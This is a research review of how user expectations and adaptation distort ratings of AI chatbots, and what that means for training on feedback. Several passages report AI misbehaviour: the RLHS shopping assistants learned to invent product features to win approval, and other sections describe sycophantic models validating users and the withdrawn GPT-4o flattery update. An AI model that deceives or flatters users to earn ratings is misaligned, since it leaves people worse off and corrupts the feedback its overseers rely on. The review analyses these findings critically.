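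Everyone then used the model to recreate a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases to fit sets of letters. An AI grader scored the results. Each step up in the model's actual quality raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations, while the description on the page made no significant difference.

The description did affect what people thought of the model. Before using it, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and the undersold group rated it at 4.79. After the tasks, the oversold group had lowered its opinion and the undersold group had raised its own. The oversold group still thought more highly of its models, even though they were worse on average, since nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst.

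People's impressions of the model improved more when they felt it had met their expectations. An increase of one standard deviation in that rating was associated with an improvement of 0.47 standard deviations in how useful and easy to use they found the model, and 0.50 in how intelligent they found it. The same increase in the quality of the work was associated with changes of −0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. People who finished the tasks feeling more capable also became more positive about the model.

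This comparison favours expectations, though. Asking whether a model met someone's expectations is close to asking whether their opinion of it went up, and the same person answered both questions in one sitting. Morabito and colleagues reply that the questions used different scales at different times, but a strong link is still unsurprising. The quality scores were also noisy enough to hide a real connection between good work and good impressions. The AI grader's scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a description can change impressions without changing the work than that quality doesn't matter to users.

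Morabito and colleagues attribute the initial gap to the page, but they describe the first survey as coming before the page. If that order is correct, the groups must have differed by chance from the start, and the gap would probably have narrowed whatever the page said. The write-up may have the order wrong, since the survey asked what people expected of "this chatbot".

The groups also worked differently, at least when inventing phrases. Oversold users sent more messages, kept them shorter and gave more orders. Undersold users took longer over each message and treated the work more as a collaboration. The phrases that oversold users submitted were about twice as close to the model's own wording. Some of these differences may come from using a weaker model rather than from expectations. Everyone also did the phrase task last, so the difference could have come from the time spent rather than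 the kind of task.

### Contrast and assimilation

Expectations can shift a person's rating away from what they expected (contrast) or towards it (assimilation). Under contrast, someone who expected a lot is less pleased with the same outcome than someone who expected little. The adaptation-level formula and prospect theory both describe contrast, because they subtract the reference point from the outcome.

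To see how the two differ, suppose a model has a quality of 5, one user expects a 7, and another expects a 3. The numbers are made up.

| | User who expected 7 | User who expected 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion before use | 7 | 3 |
| After use, if expectations stop mattering | 5 | 5 |
| After use, with assimilation | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| After use, with contrast | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The first user's opinion falls and the second user's rises in every case, so a fall in the oversold group's opinions is not evidence of contrast. Contrast and assimilation differ in which group ends up with the higher opinion. In Morabito and colleagues' study it was the oversold group, which points to assimilation. Their main text reports no statistical test of the final gap, so that gap is less certain than the one before use.

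An earlier experiment found the reverse. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a trip with a bot "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. Customer-support workers secretly wrote all the bot's replies, without knowing which description the participant had seen. People told that the bot was like an executive or a professional expected it to be more usable than the others did (3.10 versus 2.41 on a five-point scale). Afterwards, they rated it as less usable than the others did (3.58 versus 4.02) and were less willing to keep using it (3.42 versus 4.25).

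Both groups, including the people who expected a competent bot, rated it higher after use than before, and the increase was larger in the group that expected less. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that the impressive descriptions led to disappointment. In a second experiment with five descriptions, the bot described as a toddler scored 4.42 for willingness to keep using it, and the bot described as a trained professional scored 3.35. Only the toddler description stood out, with no significant differences among the other four. Describing a bot that books flights competently as a toddler is an extreme case, and a company may gain very little from a more mildly modest description.

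Descriptions of the bot's warmth had a different effect. People talked longer to a bot described as warm and were more willing to cooperate with it, which Khadpe and colleagues count as partial support for assimilation. The description did not significantly affect how warm they found the bot afterwards.

In the second experiment of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), 75 people worked through two sets of 40 word puzzles. For one set, the researchers falsely told them that an AI was reading their stress through the webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit them. People solved about 61% of the puzzles in both sets, but they rated their own performance higher in the set with the supposed AI. Their ratings fell by more than a point between the start and the end of each set, but remained higher with the supposed AI.

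Contrast would predict a different result. Without the AI, people expected to solve about 21 puzzles and solved about 24. With it, they expected to solve about 24 and did. If people judge results against expectations and had a fair idea of their scores, they should have been more pleased with the set they did without the AI, where they beat their forecast. However, the imaginary AI's effect on ratings was not reliable. In the first experiment, with 255 people, a version that supposedly responded to mistakes raised people's ratings before and after the puzzles, but the webcam version had no significant effect on either.

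The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the surprises differed in size and in how easy they were to notice. A traveller can tell whether a bot has found her a flight, but it is much harder to tell whether word puzzles are adapting to your stress, or whether a joke is as good as GPT-5 ought to produce. People can rely on the description to judge an experience that is ambiguous or close to what was described, but they notice and react when the two obviously conflict. Kosch and colleagues describe a study of video games by Michalco and colleagues that fits this account. Favourable reviews raised players' ratings of games that lived up to them, but made players harsher about games that didn't.

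The wording of the question probably matters too. "How intelligent is this model?" calls for a belief, and after half an hour with a model, a sensible person should still give some weight to what she has read about it. That alone would produce assimilation. "Did it meet your expectations?" calls for a comparison, which invites contrast. Someone could reasonably find a model clever and still be disappointed by it, and a thumbs up might express either the belief or the comparison. The three studies differ in their tasks, descriptions and questions, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most.

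A developer who wanted to correct ratings for expectations would therefore not know whether to adjust them up or down. If contrast dominates, users who were promised too much give ratings that are too low, and the assistant has an incentive to give gloomy warnings. If assimilation dominates, those users' ratings are too high, and the assistant has an incentive to boast.

Companies also have to persuade people to try the product. In Khadpe and colleagues' third study, 80 people only read the descriptions, and their interest in trying the bot averaged 2.95 for the competent-sounding ones and 1.50 for the others. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a designer could advertise a competent bot and then have it lower expectations once the conversation starts. That might well improve the ratings without improving the answers.

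### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

Those experiments each lasted a single session, too short for anyone to get used to a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the same language model and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

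The versions differed in how strongly the model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues trained a "steering vector", a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to behaviour such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. Adding the vector while the model was running made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. By varying the amount, the researchers produced five settings, from very cold to very warm. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, was much smaller than the leading systems even then.

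After each conversation, people rated the model from 0 to 100, and once a week they answered questions about their attachment to it. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| | Average lead of the warm models | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
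| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm models |

Ratings peaked at half the maximum dose of warmth. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter of the maximum.

The researchers interpret the results using a distinction from psychology between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. In the experiment, liking for the warm models declined while several signs of wanting increased. People who had used warm models were also 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. People in a parallel study who had talked to a model only once showed no such effect a month later.

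Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both had risen for 45%. For 23%, wanting had risen while liking fell, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. Both trends are noisy, so some people will fall into each category by chance, and the result doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of users became dependent. The comparison between groups is more informative. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

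The researchers also looked for attachment in people's behaviour, by letting them choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye. About 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the model only once. But warm models as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. The increase in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so part of it may have been ordinary sadness at an ending.

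None of this made a detectable difference to people's psychological health. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being with standard questionnaires before and after the month. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and neither difference was significant. The warm models put people in a slightly better mood just after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who discussed politics.

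The engagement ratings favoured the warm models, but the helpfulness ratings and health questionnaires did not. A developer who trained a model on the engagement ratings would therefore have made it warmer without measurably improving users' welfare. The warm models' lead was also nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically collect preferences in single interactions, when warmth is most appealing.

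### A moved standard or lost novelty

The warm models may have lost their lead because people came to expect warmth, or because the jokes and confidences lost their novelty. Either would explain why the warm models' engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The cold models' ratings, which rose by 0.19 points per session, help to distinguish the two explanations. The cold models were also new on the first day, so if lost novelty were the only cause, their ratings should have fallen too.

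A moving reference point predicts the rise. People who are used to ordinary chatbots start with a standard somewhere between the cold models and the warm ones. As that standard adjusts to the model they use, disappointment with a cold model and pleasure in a warm one both fade.

Other explanations are possible. Mere exposure could have raised the cold models' ratings while staleness lowered the warm models' ratings. Or people may have learned to get more out of a formal assistant, though they would then probably have found it more helpful too.

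If the lead shrank by a constant fraction each session, that fraction was about 5%, enough to halve the lead in just under three working weeks. Four weeks is too short to tell whether the lead would have disappeared or settled at a few points. In Gershman's formula, w would be zero if it disappeared and small but positive if it settled.

Swapping the models at the end would have been a better test of whether users' standards had moved or the warm model had merely become boring. If standards had moved, people who switched from a warm model to a cold one should have liked the cold one less than people who had used it all along. If the warm model had merely become boring, they should not have liked the cold one less, and might even have found the change refreshing. Kirk and colleagues didn't include a swap, but the sadness in the last week hints that standards had moved. Under the adaptation-level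 formula, even a fully adapted user feels a loss when a benefit is removed. A moving reference point could therefore explain both declining enjoyment and growing reluctance to stop, without a separate process of wanting.

People found the warm and cold models equally helpful from the start, so the steady helpfulness ratings don't show whether a difference in perceived helpfulness would fade. To find out, researchers would have to give one group a more accurate assistant and follow both groups for months. Some evidence suggests that helpfulness ratings can fade. Among people discussing personal matters, they declined by 0.28 points per session relative to those of people discussing politics.

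### Advice, usefulness and well-being

Good advice could improve someone's life long after the pleasure of the conversation has gone. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 60% of the control group.

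Their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies, and right after the conversation it was slightly worse. Talking about hobbies slightly improved people's well-being, but the improvement had gone by the follow-up. That fading isn't adaptation, because the pleasant conversation that caused the improvement was over.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Acting on any suggestion may be good for people, or those who act on suggestions may already have been about to make changes in their lives. Luettgau and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could only compare one kind of chatbot conversation with another.

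They also relied on people's own reports of following the advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, instead observed a real decision about donating money, which participants made after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. Yet donations were much the same in all three groups. An adviser that people rate as convincing may therefore not change what they do, though one decision about charity is a narrow test, and people may be more willing to take advice about their sleep or their job.

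Some ratings rise with repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations, others used one with their answers to a survey, and the rest used one with no information about them. In all three groups, people found the chatbot more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change.

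This result is compatible with what happened to the warm models, although the two look like opposites. At 5% per session, adaptation would have removed less than a fifth of an initial advantage by the fifth day, and people were still finding out what the chatbot could do. The questions also differed, and a person's belief that a chatbot is competent can grow as she sees more good answers, even if each answer pleases her less than the last. Akbulut and colleagues also analysed only people who completed all five sessions. The roughly one in ten who dropped out may have been the ones who liked the chatbot least.

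### Satisfaction with other people

Someone who gets used to instant, patient understanding from a chatbot may start to find her friends less satisfying. Her reference point would then have carried over from the chatbot to other people, and the loss would not appear in any rating of the chatbot.

Akbulut and colleagues report a possible sign of this. After the five days, participants were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice in two of the three groups, the exception being the group whose chatbot had the survey information. The evidence is weak because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. The main estimates also compare comfort with people to comfort with the chatbot, so part of the difference may come from participants growing more comfortable with the chatbot.

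In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly. Over three weeks, American adults each had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal dilemmas. Some had a sycophantic chatbot, which supported whatever they thought. Others had a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides, or one that challenged them. The study had 1,364 participants, including a group that used no chatbot.

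People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with others and did not feel significantly less understood by them, but they felt more understood by the chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for people with the sycophantic one.

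The understanding that people get from their friends stayed about the same, but satisfaction fell, as it would if the chatbot had raised a reference point that people carried over to their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the effect. But they randomized only which chatbot people used, so something else could have affected both the gap and satisfaction. For example, someone who had quarrelled with her friends that month might report a narrow gap and low satisfaction whichever chatbot she used.

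A shorter experiment with 592 people found effects in the same direction. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small.

The social interactions might also have got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic chatbot gave more self-centred advice than the other chatbots, and people who acted on it may have had less pleasant interactions as a result. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. That counts against one version of this explanation,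 but not against the possibility that acting on bad advice for three weeks made interactions worse.

Another finding fits poorly with the reference-point explanation. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, although it remembered nothing between conversations. If their standard for being understood was rising, they should have become harder for the chatbot to please too, as seems to have happened in Kirk and colleagues' study. Perhaps people use the standard only when they report how satisfied they are, and not when they report how understood they feel. Their mood after each conversation, which is closer to satisfaction, stayed flat or declined slightly.

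The study also can't show that using AI in general makes people less satisfied with human company. Ibrahim and colleagues measured social satisfaction during the three weeks, but the group without a chatbot answered surveys only at the beginning and the end, so the comparison is between two kinds of chatbot. The neutral one might have made people more satisfied than they would have been without AI.

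A developer would not have detected this effect from side-by-side choices. When 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, 55% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Training on those choices would favour the chatbot whose users were less satisfied with the people around them.

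## Models trained on immediate approval, and ratings from deployed assistants

The experiments so far measured how people rate chatbots whose behaviour was already fixed. When a developer trains a chatbot on those ratings, any errors in them can shape its behaviour. In one set of training experiments, an assistant learned to please shoppers by claiming that products had features they lacked. Companies that train on their users' reactions have run into milder versions of the same problem. Their published data come mostly from single conversations and short trials, so they are better evidence about flattery and false beliefs than about adaptation.

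### A shopping assistant trained on first impressions

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small open language models to advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three models or none. Only the assistant could see the full list of features, so the shopper had to ask. Liang and colleagues scored each outcome by what they call true utility:

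- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the feature she needed
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so that 1 is the best possible score

Liang and colleagues compared ratings of the service given before the rater learned whether the purchase was any good (immediate feedback) with ratings given afterward (hindsight feedback). Letting real people make thousands of bad purchases would be slow and unethical, so they had a larger language model play the shopper and the rater and simulate what happened after the purchase. They call this hindsight simulation.

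The difference between the two kinds of feedback comes down to whose beliefs go into the average:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) · U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution, and z is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. U is the utility she can expect in state s, given what she will do next. In the foresight value, b is her belief about how likely each state is, which depends on what the assistant told her. In the hindsight value, p comes from a model of the world that doesn't depend on the conversation. The assistant can still affect the hindsight value by changing what she buys, but not by changing what she believes about it.

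Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest assistant says so, she buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. A dishonest assistant tells her that the cheapest set has it, and she is 95% convinced. Her foresight value is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, while the hindsight value is −1. Immediate feedback therefore scores the lie above the honest answer, while hindsight feedback scores it below.

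The trained models behaved accordingly. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback falsely said two of the products had 8K resolution, while the model trained on hindsight said none did. The table gives the results for one of the models, Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. "Reinforcement learning" here means the standard method with a separate reward model.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
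|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction kept rising and true utility kept falling. The same happened when Liang and colleagues trained a newer model to recommend restaurants and online courses.

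This is the same error as when a developer stopped adding up someone's satisfaction too soon. If the shopper expected nothing in particular at the start, the lie raises her expectations by 0.9, and a rating given at that moment counts the 0.9 as if she had already received it. When the television arrives, she gets −1, which is 1.9 worse than she expected. Her two feelings, +0.9 and −1.9, add up to the correct total of −1, but the developer recorded only the first.

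Side-by-side comparisons didn't prevent this, although they work well when both answers share a reference point. The simulated rater chose between two conversations, and each conversation created its own expectations, so an assistant that exaggerated more tended to win.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches the ideal as the rater sees further ahead. The proof assumes the rater judges outcomes by fixed preferences, so it doesn't cover someone who has got used to the television by the time she rates it.

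### What human shoppers thought

Liang and colleagues tested the trained models on 200 participants recruited online. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback and half one trained on hindsight, both based on Llama-3-8b. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

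| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Users gave the models almost identical immediate ratings, although one model left its users much worse off. Among users of the model trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction at the time did not correlate significantly with true utility.

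The near-tie also weakens part of the case against human feedback. The simulated raters gave the misleading Llama-2 models close to full marks and the more honest ones much less, a strong incentive to mislead. The human participants gave the misleading model only 0.05 points more, well within the range of chance. There is little sign that they rewarded the false claims, though they didn't penalize them either. With human raters, the model might therefore have shifted more slowly towards lying than it did with simulated ones, or not at all, but Liang and colleagues did not test this by training a model on human ratings.

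The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 shows that people changed their minds when they learned the facts. Reference dependence may explain some of the drop, because a shopper who was promised 8K resolution could resent an ordinary television more than a shopper who was promised nothing would. But the people who got unsuitable products were largely those the assistant had misled, so the study can't separate the effect of the false promise from the effect of the bad purchase. A better test would give the same unsuitable television to two groups, only one of which had heard the false promise.

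The other group's ratings suggest that satisfaction is more than a prediction error. These users mostly got what they expected, so they would have been neutral if satisfaction were only a prediction error, but they still gave 3.71. Some may have repeated their first rating, especially those who hadn't bought anything and so had learned nothing new. The study doesn't test adaptation, because nobody owned a product long enough to get used to it.

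### Advice that takes the user's side

An assistant can also win approval by agreeing with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broad form of sycophancy, in which the assistant affirms the user's actions or self-image. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user even though it contradicts them.

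Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 language models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, they instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how approving replies changed people's answers compared with disapproving ones.

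| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −21% to −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% to +15% | +9% |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | about +13% or more | +13% |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much.

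The experiments had no neutral condition, so these effects are differences between approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The higher quality ratings may therefore reflect people's dislike of being told off at least as much as their enjoyment of flattery. The choice of comparison might also explain why Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more.

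Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt less inclined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence of harm to people's judgement, because forum users had already judged the poster to be in the wrong. However, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check whether anyone's relationships later suffered.

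As in the shopping study, people gave their ratings before they could see the consequences. A man who decides not to apologise to his sister will rate the advice long before he notices that she has stopped calling. But the shopper was satisfied because she expected a good television, whereas he may enjoy hearing that he is right, a pleasure that is real when he gives his rating and needn't depend on any forecast.

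Reference dependence could still affect the size of the preference. Commercial models affirm users about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did, so regular users may expect agreement and feel its absence as a loss. Cheng and colleagues did not ask what people expected, but they found that the preference for approving replies was not significantly stronger or weaker among people who used AI more. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because if satisfaction rose linearly with approval, a higher standard would lower the ratings of both kinds of reply equally and leave the preference unchanged.

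### Training on hearts

Companies have also trained models on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people could attach to replies from Meta's AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

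In a live test, giving the heart model a small weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and giving it three times that weight increased the rate by 28%. The replies became more cheerful but scored lower for helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. Users often left a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation. When Han and colleagues gave hearts too much weight, the assistant learned to produce goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

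Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they seemed to be associated with lasting satisfaction. Users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. An increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of remaining active. Thumbs up were also associated with higher odds, though less strongly, and thumbs down with lower odds. This is some evidence that immediate reactions predict more than a user's mood at the time.

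The link between giving hearts and staying is a poor reason to train on hearts. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a 28% increase in hearts adds less than 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. People who give hearts on their first day may also have arrived more enthusiastic, and people can stay for two weeks without being better off.

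Short trials make it harder to notice adaptation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The developers selected some training examples by predicting whether the user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They typically tried each promising change on 10% of users and compared those users' engagement over one week with that of users who kept the current version.

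A week is probably too short to find out whether people will go on liking a change they like at first. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the warm models' lead shrank by about 5% per session. If that rate applied here, a test with five daily sessions would record an average of 90% of the initial lead, but only 38% would be left by the twentieth session. A developer who repeated such tests for every version could keep choosing changes that please people briefly, and each test would still look like a success. *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't report whether this happened, and the gains may well have lasted.

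### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a company misreading its users' approval. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The new reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down was one of several changes in the update, which also affected how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

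The evidence about the decision to release the model is clearer. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even if user tests look good.

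In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This comes close to describing adaptation, since users might enjoy compliments on the first day and be tired of them by the thirtieth. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

But the episode was too short to show that anyone's satisfaction faded. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update after about two days of monitoring, which included feedback from users. By then, more people had tried the model in more situations, and some probably disliked it from the start. The case does show that a favourable test on a small group can miss a serious fault.

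### Thumbs ratings at Anthropic

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) drew on far more data. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to classify conversations by whether they could "disempower" users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the assistant's, or leading them to act against their own values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that strangers are following him, declare that a user's partner is a narcissist, or write all of a user's messages to a romantic interest.

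Among 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential of any one kind. Rates were higher for personal topics, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential.

To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't just reflect users rating some topics more generously than others.

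Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become actual:

| | Share of thumbs up, compared with average |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Higher |
| User adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User made a value judgement that wasn't her own | Much lower |
| User acted against her own values | Much lower |

Some users who had sent messages written by the assistant immediately regretted it and said the words didn't sound like them. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. The approval therefore seems to last until the user notices a problem, much as the shoppers stayed satisfied until they learned what they had bought.

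But that comparison is partly circular. Sharma and colleagues often identified the harmful actions and judgements by looking for regret, and a person who has just expressed regret to the assistant is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. Users who regretted an action later but never told the assistant would still count as satisfied. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

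A test of Anthropic's training methods gave a less worrying result. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model (also called a reward model) to pick the best reply from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little as the samples grew, whereas it should have risen if the model favoured such replies.

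So approval from users does not necessarily produce the same bias in a trained model. This preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and those other aims may have offset the effect of approval. The test also compared replies to the same request, whereas the thumbs data compared different conversations, and people who ask for validation may be easier to please whatever the assistant says. But the preference model did not reduce disempowering replies, and it sometimes preferred them. When an overwhelmed user asked the assistant to decide what she should do next, it scored a reply that issued orders much higher than one that offered similar advice and left the choice to her. The model that graded the replies was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

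None of these results depends on reference points, since ignorance and flattery are enough to explain them. Sharma and colleagues do raise the concern that users could gradually get used to relying on AI and fail to notice the growing harms, as may have happened with social media. They have no data on this, since they analysed each conversation separately.

Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with disempowering potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. They could not identify the cause. One possibility they suggest is that as models improved, fewer people gave feedback about basic failures, so emotionally charged conversations made up more of the rated sample. Adaptation could have the same effect. Someone who has come to expect correct answers about her taxes may stop rating them, but still give a thumbs up to a reply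 that tells her she was right to leave her husband. The ratings would then contain less and less information about whether the assistant's answers are correct.

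## Whether adapted satisfaction counts as welfare

Suppose a woman's assistant keeps giving her correct tax answers for years after she has stopped feeling pleased about them. Suppose also that a man who talks to a chatbot every evening loses touch with his friends, and after a year he no longer misses them. Ratings of how pleased they are would show neither her benefit nor his loss. Whether the ratings would mismeasure their welfare depends on what welfare is, and more data on adaptation can't settle that.

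### If welfare is how life feels

The case for trusting adapted satisfaction is that how well a life goes for someone depends only on what it is like to live it. The dialysis patients who carried handheld computers for a week were in about as good a mood as healthy people. If their days really feel that way, an onlooker who insists they are badly off is trusting his own imagination over their experience. In *QALYs versus Experience*, Kahneman (2008) gives a reason to distrust the onlooker, arguing that when sighted people say how bad blindness would be, their answers mostly measure fear.

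*Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) had earlier given this view its most exact form, defining a person's objective happiness over a period as the average of how good or bad each moment felt. Only the rule for combining the person's subjective reports is objective. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, explain that the rule assumes people can tell good moments from bad ones and stronger feelings from weaker ones, and that one person's reports are comparable with another's. It also assumes that every moment counts equally and that the order of the feelings makes no difference in itself. Since each feeling already reflects what came before it, the average takes reference points into account without anyone having to measure them.

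Kahneman had hoped this measure would also show that some benefits last even though they seem to fade, because people in good circumstances stay happier but demand more before they call themselves satisfied. In *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill* (2008), he describes how his own data refuted this idea. His team asked women to reconstruct a day, episode by episode, and say how they had felt in each. Income, marriage and education made less difference to how the women felt during the day than to how satisfied they were with their lives. The researchers had been so sure of the opposite that they misread their first results, from teachers in good and bad schools, as confirming it.

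So someone who thinks welfare is a matter of feeling can't assume that the feeling lasts and only the ratings fade. Kahneman came to explain adaptation mainly by attention. He suggests that a paraplegic person is paraplegic "part-time", when thinking about the condition or when it gets in the way, but not while laughing at a joke. In a study he describes, the value of people's cars correlated at 0.35 with the pleasure they said their cars gave them, but not at all with how much they had enjoyed driving to work that morning. Chronic pain, depression and loud noise are exceptions because they keep drawing attention.

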